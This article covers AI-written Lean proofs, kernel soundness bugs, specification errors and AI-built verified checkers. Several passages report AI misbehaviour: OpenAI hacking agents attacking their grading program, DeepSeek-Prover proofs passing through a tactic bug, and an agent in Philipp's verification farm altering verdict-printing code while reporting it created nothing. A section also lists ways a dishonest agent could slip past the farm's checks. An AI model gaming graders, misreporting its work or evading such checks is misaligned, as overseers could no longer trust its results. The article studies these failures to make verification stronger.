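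Gopinathan compares the result to Csmith's, since in both cases the faults were outside the proofs. But lean-zip's main theorem is about recovering the original data, and the test mostly checked for crashes and memory errors. The Lean language rules out many memory errors even without a theorem about the program, so the test is stronger evidence for the language than for the proof.

Other faults depend on `native_decide`, a shortcut that lets Lean run a compiled program and accept its answer without having the kernel check it. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one in a function that extracts part of a string. Given an impossibly distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Together, these results implied that an empty string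 equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed blue check marks.

Lean's list of axioms for this proof included an extra entry showing that the proof relied on compiled code, but a reader who saw only the check marks would have had no warning. Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem in about three hours but took five days to make the two versions of the function agree.

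In the cases so far, people deliberately looked for faults or built a false proof to demonstrate one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault that affected published results. Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library for a theorem that could finish a proof. In versions before 4.20.0, it could report success although the kernel had never checked a finished theorem. The tactic left a placeholder for the missing proof, and another error suppressed Lean's usual warning about placeholders.

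At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this fault. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and the other two were for problems in PutnamBench, which are taken from a university mathematics contest. The kernel was never given a complete proof to check, so it made no mistake. The evaluation treated the absence of an error message as acceptance.

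### Whether models attack checkers unasked

In *Riemann con leche*, published on December 3, 2026, Breitner writes that he has not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. He reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug and knew that case well, so he presumably doesn't count it as an unprompted attack.

It is unclear how the DeepSeek proofs bear on this remark. Nobody is known to have asked the model to look for faults, but it still produced proofs that succeeded only because of one. But the fault was outside the kernel, and three proofs don't show that the model was searching for a way to cheat. If the grader in reinforcement learning accepts proofs in which `apply?` falsely reports success, the model can learn to use `apply?` that way without anything like a plan.

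Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained in this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three cases are too few to support a claim about every loophole, but they do support the accompanying advice to use the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation. Whether a false proof is accidental or deliberate makes no difference to someone who relies on the result.

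Kang and Kim describe a clearer case of unrequested cheating, though it did not involve a proof checker. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking exercises in an isolated environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents cheated to obtain the string that would show they had completed the task, and they attacked the grading program before anything else. OpenAI had set these agents to work on breaking into systems, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model that only has to prove a theorem would act. Still, given this case, Breitner's observation is weak grounds for assuming that agents will leave checkers alone as they become more capable.

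### Whether finding faults makes checkers more trustworthy

De Moura said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening", because AI models are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels (quoted in a security notice from Openwall, 2026). One conclusion is that people should now trust kernels less. The faults in version 4.34.0 all required deliberately constructed input, and according to Lean's notes on that version, they matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. Such faults hardly mattered while people wrote nearly all proofs themselves and had little reason to attack their own checker. But a 13-million-line proof written by AI, which nobody will read, comes from an untrusted source. A kernel that is adequate against honest mistakes can therefore be inadequate against a model that keeps trying until something passes.

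One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that AI has made kernels more trustworthy, since the models found faults they had not introduced. Suppose a kernel has ten faults, and an AI search finds seven, which the developers then fix. The bug reports may lower users' opinion of the kernel, but it is safer than before. Breitner reports that Lean's developers, besides fixing individual faults, encouraged people to write more checkers and simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write.

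The second conclusion seems right about the software, but nobody knows how many faults remain. Stérin's search in March found no faults in Lean's official kernel, but by mid-September the developers had fixed six soundness faults there, most of which were probably present in March. Kang and Kim point out that there is still no certificate that the current kernel is sound. The evidence would be better if people kept searching at least as hard, with stronger models, and found fewer and fewer faults. Breitner describes the bugs of 2026 as a "short spike", which would fit that pattern, but only a few months have passed since the September fixes.

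How much safer a user is also depends on what they run. A repair protects only people who install it, and nanoda's was already available when an older copy accepted the Collatz disproof. Reporting a fault publicly can also help attackers for a while. After Selsam reported that the kernel gave inconsistent results about equality, an OpenAI agent used the report to produce two proofs of False. Someone who checks AI-written proofs with the latest kernel and a current copy of nanoda is better protected than any Lean user was in early 2026. But attackers now know where the faults in older kernels are, which leaves anyone relying on an old copy of a single kernel exposed.

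## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

Even if every checker works perfectly, somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it as a human responsibility.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, gives a two-line example. The first line loads Mathlib, and the second defines a statement called FermatsLastTheorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is only about positive integers.

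Lean compiles these lines without an error because they only state a claim, without proving it. Nobody could prove this claim, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. If the second line had covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat proved, the kernel would correctly have accepted a proof of that weaker statement under the name FermatsLastTheorem.

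### Four questions about a Lean proof

In November 2026, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all of them. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's official kernel?

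Software can mostly handle the last three, for example by listing the axioms a proof uses or checking the proof with other kernels, but the first needs someone who understands both texts.

Artificial Wasteland is a personal website written by AI, and its pages cite 26 Lean files. The site applied the four questions to these files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that their pages said they avoided. AI readers also compared the pages with the files and found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove, along with twenty other discrepancies. In most of those twenty, the file proves something about its own definition of a thing, but the page describes the thing itself. The AI readers' counts depend on their judgement, but they show how a page can mislead someone who doesn't read the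 file, even when every kernel accepts that file.

### How much there is to read

A Lean expert would spot the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem at once, because the statement uses only numbers and powers. Mathlib also contains a correct version. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved something, says that Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

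That can take a lot of reading when Mathlib also lacks the definitions. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The list has several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formally verified proof of the classification. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of that library, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

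Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false, so Axiom's system could not have proved it. But this reasoning only covers mistakes that make the statement false. It does not cover, for example, a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, which would have made the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

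Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem has the opposite problem. Its statement is short, but somebody has to compile its 13-million-line proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, his own machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The first outside check therefore relied on hardware from the company whose AI wrote the proof. Sceptics could rent a similar machine to avoid relying on Anthropic's hardware, but few could run the check on a laptop.

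### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 contained 722 papers on 372 problems, but counts of how many came with Lean code differ. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions formalizations of "many of the proofs" and says more will follow, but gives no number. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42%, apparently of the problems, came with a complete Lean proof. In November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, had at least some Lean code, and later in the same post he counted 290 theorems with Lean code. The figures may differ partly because some count papers and others count problems or theorems, and because some include partial formalizations.

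In about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement" and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main result. However, a reader who hears only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

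The remaining cases also need someone to compare the formal statements with the original problems. On October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that they matched. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean code "could have issues". The three papers with the sign error had no Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew them the day after the release because the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, repairs that Leech and colleagues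 consider normal for frontier mathematics.

### A written proof and its Lean version

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that, under a suitable external force, a solution can "blow up", or grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalization. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that some intermediate results differ.

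One of these results, Lemma 8.6, concerns an auxiliary equation whose solution for a given function F is written N⁻¹F. The lemma limits how large this solution and its derivatives can be. The notation ‖F‖ₘ means the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m.

| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Written proof | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that can depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean proof needs m + 5, so the Lean bound is weaker. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms and use derivatives of F to make them shrink fast enough. The Lean proof makes them shrink faster than the written proof does, which requires the extra derivative.

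Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The Lean version includes a quantity that the written bound doesn't, and its proof uses a different argument.

Such differences are unsurprising, because an AI model that translates a proof can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original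 proof was correct.

So the Lean code does not show that OpenAI's written proof is correct, and referees still have to read that proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong. The differences do not cast doubt on the theorem either, because the Lean proof does not use the four-derivative bound, and the theorem would hold even if that bound were false. But the differences could mislead people who want to learn from the written argument, or who reuse one of its lemmas in their own work because they believe Lean has checked it.

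### Translation and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve it in general.

Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that contains a list of polynomials. The textbook's author picks one and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation setting it to zero has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if such an n exists. If none exists, r refers to nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence.

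For any single n, someone who could solve the halting problem could tell whether the equation has a solution by asking whether a program that searches for one ever stops. But to establish that no suitable n exists, they would have to ask this about infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues show that if the equations have at least nine unknowns, no program can decide the question for every polynomial on the list, even if it could solve the halting problem. They extend the result to still harder problems.

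Lean doesn't catch this kind of mistake. If the equation is x + y − n = 0, then x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so no suitable n exists. A natural Lean translation uses a function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. The code then sets n = 0 and r = 1 without an error, and Lean accepts the trivial algebra.

The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but it doesn't show that translators will often fail on ordinary mathematics, where authors usually know that the things they define exist. A translator could also decline doubtful cases, or add "if such an n exists" to the statement so that readers can see the assumption. Mistakes in real translations are better evidence of how much the problem matters in practice.

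### Errors in benchmark statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five collections of problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal statements, counting the different versions of each collection. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, but this number doesn't give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are false alarms. In 398 cases, the checks produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or *vacuous*, meaning that its assumptions could never all hold.

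Vacuous statements, such as the contradictory theorem about SP1, are easy to prove. One problem in the CombiBench collection assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than a given number, but it defined periods in a way that gave every sequence a shorter one, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption.

Other errors were omissions. One statement about vector spaces left out the condition that the space has finitely many dimensions, which the result needs. Another included the inequality to be proved but left out the second half of the problem, which was to find when the two sides are equal.

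A formula in Lean can also look the same as in a textbook but mean something else, because Lean assigns values to expressions that would otherwise be undefined. It sets 2/0 to 0, and 2 − 3 to 0 for natural numbers.

A faithful translation can still be wrong if the original contains an error. The source of one ProverBench problem swapped x and u, so the problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, instead of u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation and gives u = 1, but then x + u√3 is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

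Errors of this kind distort test results, because a prover gets undeserved credit for problems that are too easy and loses points on those that are impossible. One of the collections, miniF2F, dates from 2022, well before AI translation became practical, so AI is not the only source of specification errors.

### Ways to check a statement

Building on definitions that experts have already checked leaves less new material to read. This works well for subjects Mathlib covers, but checking new definitions takes experts' time. A wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI's role but warn that a badly done rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

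Some of the work doesn't require an expert in Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes people guiding the definitions and statements while AI writes the code. Taylor had limited programming experience, but after about ten hours of classes he could confidently check that AI had formalized his papers correctly. But he already knew exactly what his theorems were supposed to say, whereas a reader of OpenAI's papers would have to work that out first. Locking the statement before the AI starts on the proof stops it from switching to an easier one, but doesn't correct a statement that was wrong from the beginning.

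People can also test a definition by proving simple theorems about it. For a sporadic group, they could ask an AI model to prove that the group as defined has the known number of elements. In the textbook example, they could ask for a proof that a suitable n exists, and the attempt would fail. The kernel checks the proofs, so a person only has to read a few short statements. But these tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so a definition can pass many of them and still be wrong in an unusual case.

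In *back-translation*, an AI model turns the Lean code back into ordinary language, and a person compares the result with the original. The person doesn't have to read Lean, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that the second translation may be unfaithful too. A model that sees the name FermatsLastTheorem might write out the famous theorem instead of translating the code, which would hide the missing condition.

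Finally, a second AI model can compare the two texts. In spring 2026, Meta's researchers had AI translate large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and they relied mainly on AI for this comparison. The translation produced about 500,000 lines of code, and Lean accepted 45,000 definitions and theorems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then examined the code. One looked at a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that the part on algebraic geometry had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. These users looked at parts of the collection, so their comments don't give an overall error rate, but they show that the AI reviewers had approved translations with serious mistakes.

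As with other AI reviews, people can confirm a reported difference but largely have to trust a report that the texts match. ChatGPT also identified the difference between four and five derivatives when Bastounis and colleagues asked about Lemma 8.6. It quoted the relevant passages from both versions, so a mathematician can confirm the difference by reading them.

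## Proof checkers built with AI and proved correct

A proof checker is a program, so people can state formally that it never accepts a false claim and try to prove that statement. A *verified checker* comes with a machine-checked proof of that statement. Before 2026, building one took experts years. After AI searches exposed faults in Lean's kernel and other checkers, people began using AI to build verified checkers.

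### How to prove a checker sound

The small checker described earlier accepted a certificate showing that four conditions on x and y contradict each other. The checker is sound because any values of x and y that make the earlier lines true also make each new line true. It accepts a new line only if supposing that line false would leave some cited line with no true alternative. Since the cited lines are true, the new line must be true. Applied to each line in turn, this means that any values that meet the original conditions also make the last line true. The last line is a contradiction, which no values make true, so no values meet the original conditions.

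This argument covers every certificate the checker could accept, including malicious ones. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) uses the same idea for a related type of certificate. Szeider proved the checker function sound in Lean and runs it as compiled code. This lets it handle certificates with tens of thousands of steps, for which an ordinary Lean proof would run out of memory, but it requires users to trust the compiler.

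A checker for Lean proofs needs a more complex argument, because Lean expressions can stand for much more than true and false. The soundness proof interprets each expression as a set. The type of natural numbers becomes the set of natural numbers, and a false statement becomes the empty set. The proof shows that whenever the checker accepts that an expression has a certain type, the expression's set is a member of the type's set. A proof of False would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members, so the checker can't accept one.

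The soundness proof has its own trusted base, which includes the definitions used in the soundness statement, the program that checked the proof, and the compiler and hardware used to run the finished checker. It also includes an assumption about sets, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents Lean from proving its own logic consistent without one.

That assumption adds little to what Lean's users already believe. As Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC with infinitely many very large sets of the kind Werner used is consistent. They also note that the two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

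### Earlier verified checkers

Jared Davis's Milawa, the subject of a 2009 dissertation, starts with a checker of about 1,700 lines that accepts only very small steps. Davis then wrote a checker that accepts larger steps, and used the small one to check a proof that anything the larger one accepts can also be proved, at greater length, in small steps. Repeating this produced a powerful system whose users only have to trust the smallest checker, which is simple enough to read. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4, a different proof assistant, to prove that the smallest checker is sound.

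Candle (2022) is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers also worked in HOL4 and used a verified compiler so that the soundness proof covers the machine code.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes a checker for much of Rocq's logic and a proof, written in Rocq, that the checker is correct. The proof assumes that every computation in that logic finishes, which Rocq can't prove about itself.

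Carneiro considers MetaRocq the closest relative of lean4lean, a Lean checker written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it. Carneiro has proved parts of lean4lean correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But in August 2026 the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that completing that part of the proof would have exposed the fault. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

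### How Breitner and Claude built con-leche

Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean while AI models kept finding faults. On July 30, five days after the false Collatz disproof appeared, he asked Claude for a less ambitious program. For any proof it checked, the program would justify each of its steps in set theory, but it would not come with a proof that it was always right.

Claude started from a copy of nanoda and added a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. For example, when the checker simplified 2 + 3 to 5, it also had to prove that both expressions stand for the same set. When it worked out that 5 is a natural number, it had to prove that the set for 5 belongs to the set of natural numbers.

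After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Building all the set-theory statements took a lot of work, and the checker also had to repeat some tests. For example, before replacing double(3) with 3 + 3, it had to confirm separately that 3 was a permitted input. Under ordinary typing rules, this is guaranteed if double(3) has a type, but in set theory double(3) can belong to a set even if 3 is not a permitted input. Breitner calls the extra work a "certification tax".

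Breitner abandoned this version but considers it a crucial step because of a by-product, a tool for inductive types. When Lean's kernel builds simpler equivalents of a nested type, it copies over the rules for using them. Breitner needed proofs that the copied rules hold, so he wrote the tool to produce them. The tool, announced on August 17, can build an equivalent of any inductive type from five basic ones, such as equality and the natural numbers. It also proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the equivalent obeys the right rules. Someone writing a verified checker could then justify special rules for five types instead of for every type users might define.

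Breitner eventually produced a checker called con-leche. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and its soundness proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof follows a construction by Carneiro and shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Because the proof covers all inputs, con-leche doesn't have to build set-theory proofs as it runs. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

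Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35.0. De Moura described that version on October 15, eleven weeks after Breitner's first request to Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports con-leche's best-known use, in November, when mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

De Moura does not state how much of the code or proof a person read. This hardly matters for the proof, because a kernel checked it, but somebody still has to read the soundness statement and the definitions behind it.

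In the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones. It declined to judge the other nine because it doesn't support every feature of Lean.

### A checker for Lean, proved sound in Lean

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. That looks circular, because people wanted a verified checker partly to guard against faults in that kernel.

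If con-leche has a bug that makes its soundness theorem false, and Lean's logic is consistent, then the official kernel must also have a bug that let it accept the proof. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug. But Claude presumably revised the proof until the kernel accepted it, and that process can hit a kernel bug without any intent to cheat.

Even so, con-leche's users depend less on the official kernel. People who use that kernel directly need it to be right about every proof they check, including future ones designed to fool it, while con-leche's users only need the kernel to have been right about one proof, which anyone can check again with other programs. One of the arena's tests is a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, apparently an export of the checker and its soundness proof. Nanoda, lean4lean and a checker written in C# all accept it. Con-leche accepts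 it too, but a faulty verifier might also approve itself, as Abramson pointed out in 1979.

Paulson doubts that extra checkers are useful enough to justify storing proofs for them. On July 30, he wrote on Machine Logic that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Selsam had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker can help, though it doesn't show how often one will.

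If Lean's logic were inconsistent, rerunning the proof would not help, but a soundness proof in another system would help, like the HOL4 proofs for Milawa and Candle. Carneiro's original argument for an earlier version of Lean also gives some protection, since mathematicians can follow it on paper.

The soundness theorem also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime con-leche depends on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's would have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs. But con-ron relies on con-leche's soundness theorem, so a mistake in the statement of that theorem would affect both.

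A finished lean4lean would add a separately developed soundness proof. Its code closely follows the official kernel, so the proof would also be evidence about the kernel's design. De Moura expected lean4lean to be finished within a few months. Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic, so Breitner has to update con-leche's proof to match.

### A verification farm that distrusts its own tools

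Besides proof assistants, people rely on *solvers*, programs that search for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that there are no such values, which in a security analysis may mean that no attack exists. With that answer, there is nothing to inspect unless the solver also supplies a certificate.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, presents a "verification farm" that accepts such answers only if a verified checker approves their certificates. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the specifications, proofs and code. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but doesn't review the code or the proofs. The agents build a checker in four steps:

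1. They write a specification in Isabelle. It defines, for example, what "unsatisfiable" means and which steps a certificate may contain.
2. A person reviews whether it captures what they want, and other agents look for counterexamples. The farm then freezes the specification so that the agents building the checker can't weaken it.
3. Agents prove in Isabelle that a checker following these rules is sound, and Isabelle generates a slow reference checker.
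4. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust. They verify it with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, against a line-by-line copy of the specification.

Every certificate format therefore has two checkers, except the one for problems about bit-level computer arithmetic, which has one. Each program also has a *trust manifest*, a list of everything its users still have to trust, such as unproved assumptions and the code that reads files. The farm doesn't count an agent's report about its own work as evidence, so a separate agent reruns all the tests from scratch.

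The fast checkers have a circularity problem similar to con-leche's. Verus turns each program into a series of queries for z3, a large solver, and accepts the program if z3 answers "unsatisfiable" every time. The farm would therefore depend on the kind of solver whose answers it was built to check. The agents modified z3 to produce certificates, and the farm's checkers examined every answer. The reference checkers, which come from Isabelle, don't depend on Verus or z3, so they can remove the circularity.

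The farm certified all 3,726 queries, 3,710 of them with two checkers. Checking took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had originally needed. But 3,533 of the queries came from verifying the farm's own three fast checkers, and the other 193 came from small examples that Philipp or the agents had written. Philipp therefore does not treat the 100% success rate as an estimate of the rate for other people's software.

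The agents also modified clingo, a solver that can report that no solution exists or that a solution is the best possible. In 15,693 runs on benchmark problems, both checkers accepted 15,662 certificates. The other 31 runs did not produce a valid certificate.

### Faults in other checkers and solvers

Philipp compared the verified checkers with existing tools and found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers.

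| Program | Type | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | Proof checker | Accepts a final contradiction without any reasons |
| lrat-trim | Proof checker | Accepts a proof that misuses a condition that is always true |
| drat-trim | Proof checker | Reads −010 as −8 instead of −10 |
| z3 | Solver | Calls some solvable problems about finite sets unsatisfiable |
| clasp, part of clingo | Solver | Finds no solution to a problem that has two, and can report a wrong optimum |
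| Boolector and Bitwuzla | Solvers | Misread definitions that are meant to apply simultaneously |
| Sundance | Solver | Proves a different problem unsatisfiable |

For example, lrat-check accepted a "proof" that "x or y" and "not-x or y" contradict each other, although both are true whenever y is true. A user of this checker would have gained nothing from asking the solver for a certificate. The farm's checkers rejected every invalid certificate.

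Sundance's fault is different because its certificate was valid. The solver ignored commands that withdraw conditions, so it proved that a longer list of conditions was unsatisfiable. One of the farm's verified checkers correctly accepted the proof because it received the longer list too. To catch this, a checker has to read the original problem instead of the solver's version.

Philipp reported most of the faults on November 18, 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both of its faults, and z3's maintainers had fixed two of its three.

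### Attacks on the farm's own rules

Philipp also tested whether a dishonest agent could get a false result through the farm. Philipp first planned to have AI agents invent attacks, but their safety guardrails blocked or stopped the work. Before that happened, one agent had altered the code that prints a checker's verdict but reported that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of deliberate defects and ran each through the farm's real checks.

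The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the program that checks Verus's translations caught every faulty one. The tools that enforce the farm's rules failed in six places. They did not fully protect frozen specifications, missed two ways of hiding an unproved assumption, and accepted tests that tested nothing. The agents were told to check translations, but no tool required it. Finally, the proofs did not cover the code that prints the verdict, so a checker could correctly reject a certificate and still display it as verified.

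After repairs, the tools caught every defect on the list, but Philipp designed the repairs with those defects in mind, which weakens the evidence. The tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

### What people still have to trust

The agents wrote more than 87,000 lines of Rust and 44,000 lines of Isabelle for the farm. Users don't have to trust the proofs in this code or z3's answers to the certified queries. They still have to trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the first stages of Verus's translation, the code that reads inputs and prints verdicts, and above all the specifications. Philipp knows of three bugs in those first stages, each of which lets Verus accept a false claim about a program. The farm would certify the resulting queries because the errors occur before the stage it checks.

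AI also wrote some of this trusted code, and no person has read it. A reviewer made 18 deliberate changes to one program that reads solver queries, and the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of these could have led the farm to certify a false claim, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 changes.

A specification can also omit a requirement. One of the farm's specifications requires only that accepted certificates be valid. A checker that secretly rejected certain valid certificates, or sent a copy of its input to a third party, would still satisfy it. No proof would reveal the omission, so the person reviewing the specification has to notice it.

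AI reviewers helped here, but not reliably. Separate agents reviewed the specification for checking Verus's translations six times, and four of the reviews found serious problems, although the validation program had reported complete success every time. The two reviews that found nothing are harder to interpret, because all the agents came from one family of models, and Philipp acknowledges that working separately does not make their errors independent. Isabelle's kernel can reject a faulty proof even if other agents approve it, but if the agents share a misunderstanding about a specification, only the human reviewer is left to catch it. Philipp suggests using a model from another family for one member of each pair, which would make shared errors less likely.

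## How the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

In November 2026, mathematicians used several of these checkers, including con-leche, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The hypothesis states that ζ is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

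On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that he published a four-page note, which did not contain the proof, and a Lean archive of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading the archive at one line per second would take about 200 days. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), the code had no comments, and a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge did not publish that version and had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct.

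### The line that people had to read

Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis fits on one line. The table gives its parts in order.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

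Without the third part the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The fourth part is there because ζ is undefined at 1, but Lean gives ζ(1) a meaningless value of about −0.977. This happens because Mathlib's construction divides by 1 − s, and Lean sets 1/0 to 0.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe their construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first formal statement left out the condition that s ≠ 1, and that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value Lean assigns to zeta at 1 had been 0, the statement would have been false. Because that value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and the two versions can be proved equivalent in Lean.

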